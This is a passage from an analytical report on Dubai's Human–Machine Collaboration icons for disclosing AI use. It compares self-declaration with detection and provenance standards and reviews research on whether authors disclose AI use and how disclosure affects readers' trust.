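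David Boast of Endava argued that audiences already assume AI played some part in a work, so they need to know what that part was. The icons suit this purpose well because they combine levels and functions. But Boast warned that the system could backfire if it was unclear or not credible, and he thought consistency mattered most. Consistency will be difficult while each sector or institution writes its own guidelines, so a "Machine assisted" advertisement from one agency may involve much more AI than one from another.

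Boast would also like something like a "blue tick" for creative authenticity. This would be a different kind of scheme, because a tick is worth having only if someone other than the author awards it. DFF would need people to examine drafts, prompts and working files, and a way to withdraw the tick from authors who had misled them. Chehade has ruled out that sort of policing for the icons.

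## What a reader can conclude from a label

Nobody outside the project checks an HMC label, so a reader has only the author's account of how people and machines made the work. An author who puts Human led beside the Writing icon is claiming that a person wrote the text and a machine corrected or improved it. If one level covers the whole report, the claim is vaguer because that level may be wrong for some stages.

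### What the author is claiming

An HMC icon describes how work was made, not how accurate it is, so a Machine led translation may contain fewer errors than a Human led one. The white paper borrows the term "process-based" from a policy brief by MIT researchers. The 2023 version of that brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content* by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, distinguishes labels that explain how someone made a piece of content from labels that warn it could mislead. AI use is often a poor guide to whether content misleads. Digital art made from a text prompt may deceive nobody, and an editor can cut genuine footage to give a false impression without using AI. The HMC icons give only the first kind of information, so a misleading chart that someone drew by hand would still be labelled All human.

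Even an honest label rests on personal judgement, as Chehade acknowledged to Khaleej Times. Readers can therefore conclude little from the difference between neighbouring levels such as Human led and Machine assisted. They can conclude more from the difference between Human led and Machine led, because the human and the machine have swapped roles.

The icons also don't name the model, which DFF assigns to the methods section. Many readers may not need that information. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, surveyed 109 computer science researchers. Fewer than half wanted a disclosure to name the model, but 71% wanted the authors to take responsibility for the work. DFF holds authors responsible at every level, but no HMC icon indicates this, so a reader who sees only the icons won't know it.

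The survey gives some support to DFF's pairing of levels with functions. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how necessary it was to disclose AI use in each of 21 research tasks. Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when the author did most of it. Both the stage of the work and the degree of AI involvement mattered to these researchers, although they were volunteers from a single field.

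### Why DFF relies on the author's word

Chehade argues for self-declaration because the author knows how the work was made, whereas detection tools and watermarks look only at the output and have technical limits. The claim about detection tools and watermarks is well founded. Wittenberg and colleagues explain that detectors search for statistical patterns, give probabilities instead of definite answers, and can miss content designed to evade them. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 readers with expertise in machine learning. These readers also had trouble. They could not reliably tell human abstracts from those that a language model had written or edited, though they were confident in their answers.

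Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text could not check most of the functions that the HMC icons cover. It might show that a machine produced a paragraph, but not whether a person or a machine thought of the research question or interpreted the data.

The second half of the argument is weak because authors know the process but may not report it truthfully. A consultant who charges for expert analysis has a reason to choose Human led for a chapter that a chatbot drafted, and nobody has to check. Wittenberg and colleagues made the same objection in the brief that DFF cites for its process-based approach. They considered voluntary self-disclosure easy to introduce but "insufficient", because the people whose use of AI does most harm are unlikely to admit to it. They were writing about images, audio and video on online platforms, where posters can be anonymous. A Dubai department publishes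 under its own name and has less reason to lie, but the objection still applies to anyone who would benefit from looking less dependent on machines.

Chehade's comparison omits the option of attaching a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and later changes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains a standard for such records. Wittenberg and colleagues consider them harder to manipulate than self-disclosure, if enough companies adopt the standard. A signed record could confirm that an image came from a generator, and so support or contradict the label on a report's visuals, but it would help little with Ideation, which may leave no file.

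### Do authors disclose their use of AI?

Academic publishing offers the best evidence, since many journals require authors to declare AI use but have no sure way to check. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure. They also examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (about 0.1%) declared that AI had helped with the writing. The rate was only 0.01% at the start of that period but had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, when they estimated that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI text for every one that declared it.

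That ratio is probably too high. He and Bu counted declarations only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals collect them elsewhere, for example in the submission system. Their method can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. But even if five times as many authors had made declarations, there would still be eight papers with signs of AI for each declaration. The method cannot distinguish light polishing from wholesale drafting, which supports Chehade's point about the limits of looking at outputs.

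The American Association for Cancer Research found that 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024 probably contained AI-generated text, and that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) relays these figures from a Nature report.

Disclosure is much more common at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 submissions they examined from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let them disclose it in a submission checklist. Computer scientists may be more comfortable admitting to AI use, but giving them an obvious place to do so probably helped. Dubai departments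 could reserve a space for the icons in their report templates.

More labels would not necessarily give readers more information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It said that a language model had only polished the writing and that the authors had developed all the ideas and analyses themselves. This may have been true of some of the papers, but the authors had clearly not written the statement to describe their own work. Copying would be harder to notice with the HMC icons, which are designed to look the same in every report.

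Some researchers admit that they hide AI use, or would. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a Nature survey of about 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not but would be willing to. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), the owner of an academic editing company reports a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

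None of these figures comes from Dubai, so they don't give an error rate for HMC labels. But they show that a missing declaration is weak evidence of human work. *Lexical Diffusion*, which found declarations of AI writing help in 28 of 633 ophthalmology articles, warns against concluding anything about actual AI use from the presence or absence of a declaration.

### Does disclosure build trust?

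The best-known experiments suggest that disclosing AI use reduces trust, whereas DFF expects transparency to help readers and Chehade thinks consultants can use the icons to build trust with clients. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI than in those who did not. A favourable view of technology reduced the effect but did not remove it. According to the abstract of the research article, *The transparency dilemma*, trust also falls when disclosure is mandatory, so a department can't count on Sheikh Hamdan's directive to protect its reputation.

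In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann traced the trust penalty to three perceptions. Disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, the person less committed to the job, and the result less authentic.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use. This favours honesty only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure reduces trust in an author by *d*, exposure reduces it by a larger amount *e*, and the probability of exposure is *p*. In terms of reputation alone, an author does better by hiding AI use when *p* × *e* < *d*, or *p* < *d*/*e*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, the threshold is a one-half chance of exposure. The chance is probably far lower for an HMC label, since there are no checks and no announced penalties.

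Most of this research compares disclosure with no disclosure, whereas the HMC icons have five levels. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing graded labels. It randomly assigned 505 Americans to see one of four authorship labels or no label, and each participant then judged 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. All groups judged the same comments, which people had written with AI assistance regardless of the label shown. The table matches each label to the nearest HMC level and gives average scores on a five-point scale.

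| Label in the experiment | Nearest HMC level | Trust in the commenter | Perceived logic of the flawed comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | All human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | Human led | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | Machine led | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | All machine | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | None | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Participants understood the two mixed labels much as DFF defines its levels. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that people had refined. Ordinary readers therefore seem able to grasp DFF's distinction.

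When the label put the human first, participants were much more likely to accept bad arguments and spent about three minutes less on the task. The labels made no such difference to sound arguments. A reader who sees "Human led" on a policy report should therefore check its reasoning as carefully as they would without the label.

The AI label did not reduce trust compared with no label, which fits poorly with Schilke and Reimann's results. Perhaps people already suspect that AI wrote an unlabelled comment online. Commenters gained most when they appeared to have done more of the work themselves, which gives people a reason to overstate the human role. The experiment tested worded labels on short comments by strangers and had no equivalent of Machine assisted, so the results may not apply to icons on a government report.

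The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects how readers respond. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 participants news articles with no disclosure, a single line or a detailed statement. Only the detailed statement lowered trust and willingness to subscribe. Both disclosures led readers to check sources more often, which is useful before they base a decision on the text. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted to be able to look up the details. An HMC icon on the cover with a fuller note inside would suit both groups, though a study of 40 people is modest evidence for this.

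Layout can also distort how readers judge AI's share of the work. *More Human or More AI?* tested four displays of the same kinds of human–AI collaboration in journalism with 32 participants. The timeline arranged by role made mostly human articles seem more AI-made than the other three displays did. The timeline arranged by task made mostly AI articles seem more human than the text and chatbot versions did. HMC labels also combine roles with tasks, and they could make work seem either more human or more AI-made than it was.

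Readers may also treat a label about process as a judgement of accuracy. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI images from social media. In the first, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, about half the effect of a "Manipulated" label. That doubt was justified because the images were misleading. If readers react to Machine led in the same way, an accurate report with that label will lose credibility it deserves.

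None of these experiments tested the HMC icons. Together they give little reason to expect the icons to make readers trust an author more, and some reason to expect a human-sounding label to make readers less careful.

### How to check a label

Most readers have only the published report, but they can check it for contradictions. If a disclaimer mentions AI translation and the label has no Translation icon, one of them is incomplete. The methods section or disclaimer should also describe what the tool did and who checked its work. Journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* mostly expected a disclosure to name the tool, specify its task and confirm the author's responsibility, but they often found these details missing. Searching for a sentence from the disclosure may show whether the author copied it from elsewhere.

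Someone who commissioned the report, or who supervises or marks the author's work, can ask for more:

- **Drafts and version history** can show who produced the first full version and how much a later rewrite changed. A long passage that appears all at once came from somewhere else, though that could be the author's own notes.
- **Prompts and chat logs** show whether the author supplied the argument or only the topic.
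- **Analysis files** show whether a person reviewed what the machine did, for instance by correcting the topics it gave to interview passages.

An author could edit or withhold working files, but faking a consistent set is harder than picking a different icon. A department could require contractors to keep these files and inspect a few at random. To check the findings, readers still have to verify the sources and calculations, whatever level of AI involvement the label shows.

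### Labels that the law requires

The HMC icons cannot replace the legal labels that Norton Rose Fulbright mentions, partly because the laws classify content differently. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. It also requires anyone who publishes deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, to tell the audience. Such text is exempt from this second requirement if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A policy report that a chatbot drafted and an official reviewed could therefore need no notice to readers under Article 50, yet it would be Machine led in Dubai's system. *More Human or More AI?* points out that audiences still want to know about AI use after human review, and the HMC icons would tell them about it in cases like this, where the law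 does not require a notice.

A documentary labelled Human led might still need a legal notice for one realistic AI-generated scene of a real politician, and the icon would not provide it. The icons in the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content are meant to help publishers meet this duty to tell the audience, while DFF's five levels describe how people and machines shared the work.

China requires visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, calls for "clear, conspicuous" disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio, as Wittenberg and colleagues note in their 2025 article. The Act applies to providers of large AI systems, whereas the HMC icons are for authors. A Dubai agency that publishes an AI-generated video abroad should check the local rules first, and leave any marks the AI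 tool embedded in the file intact when it adds the HMC icons.
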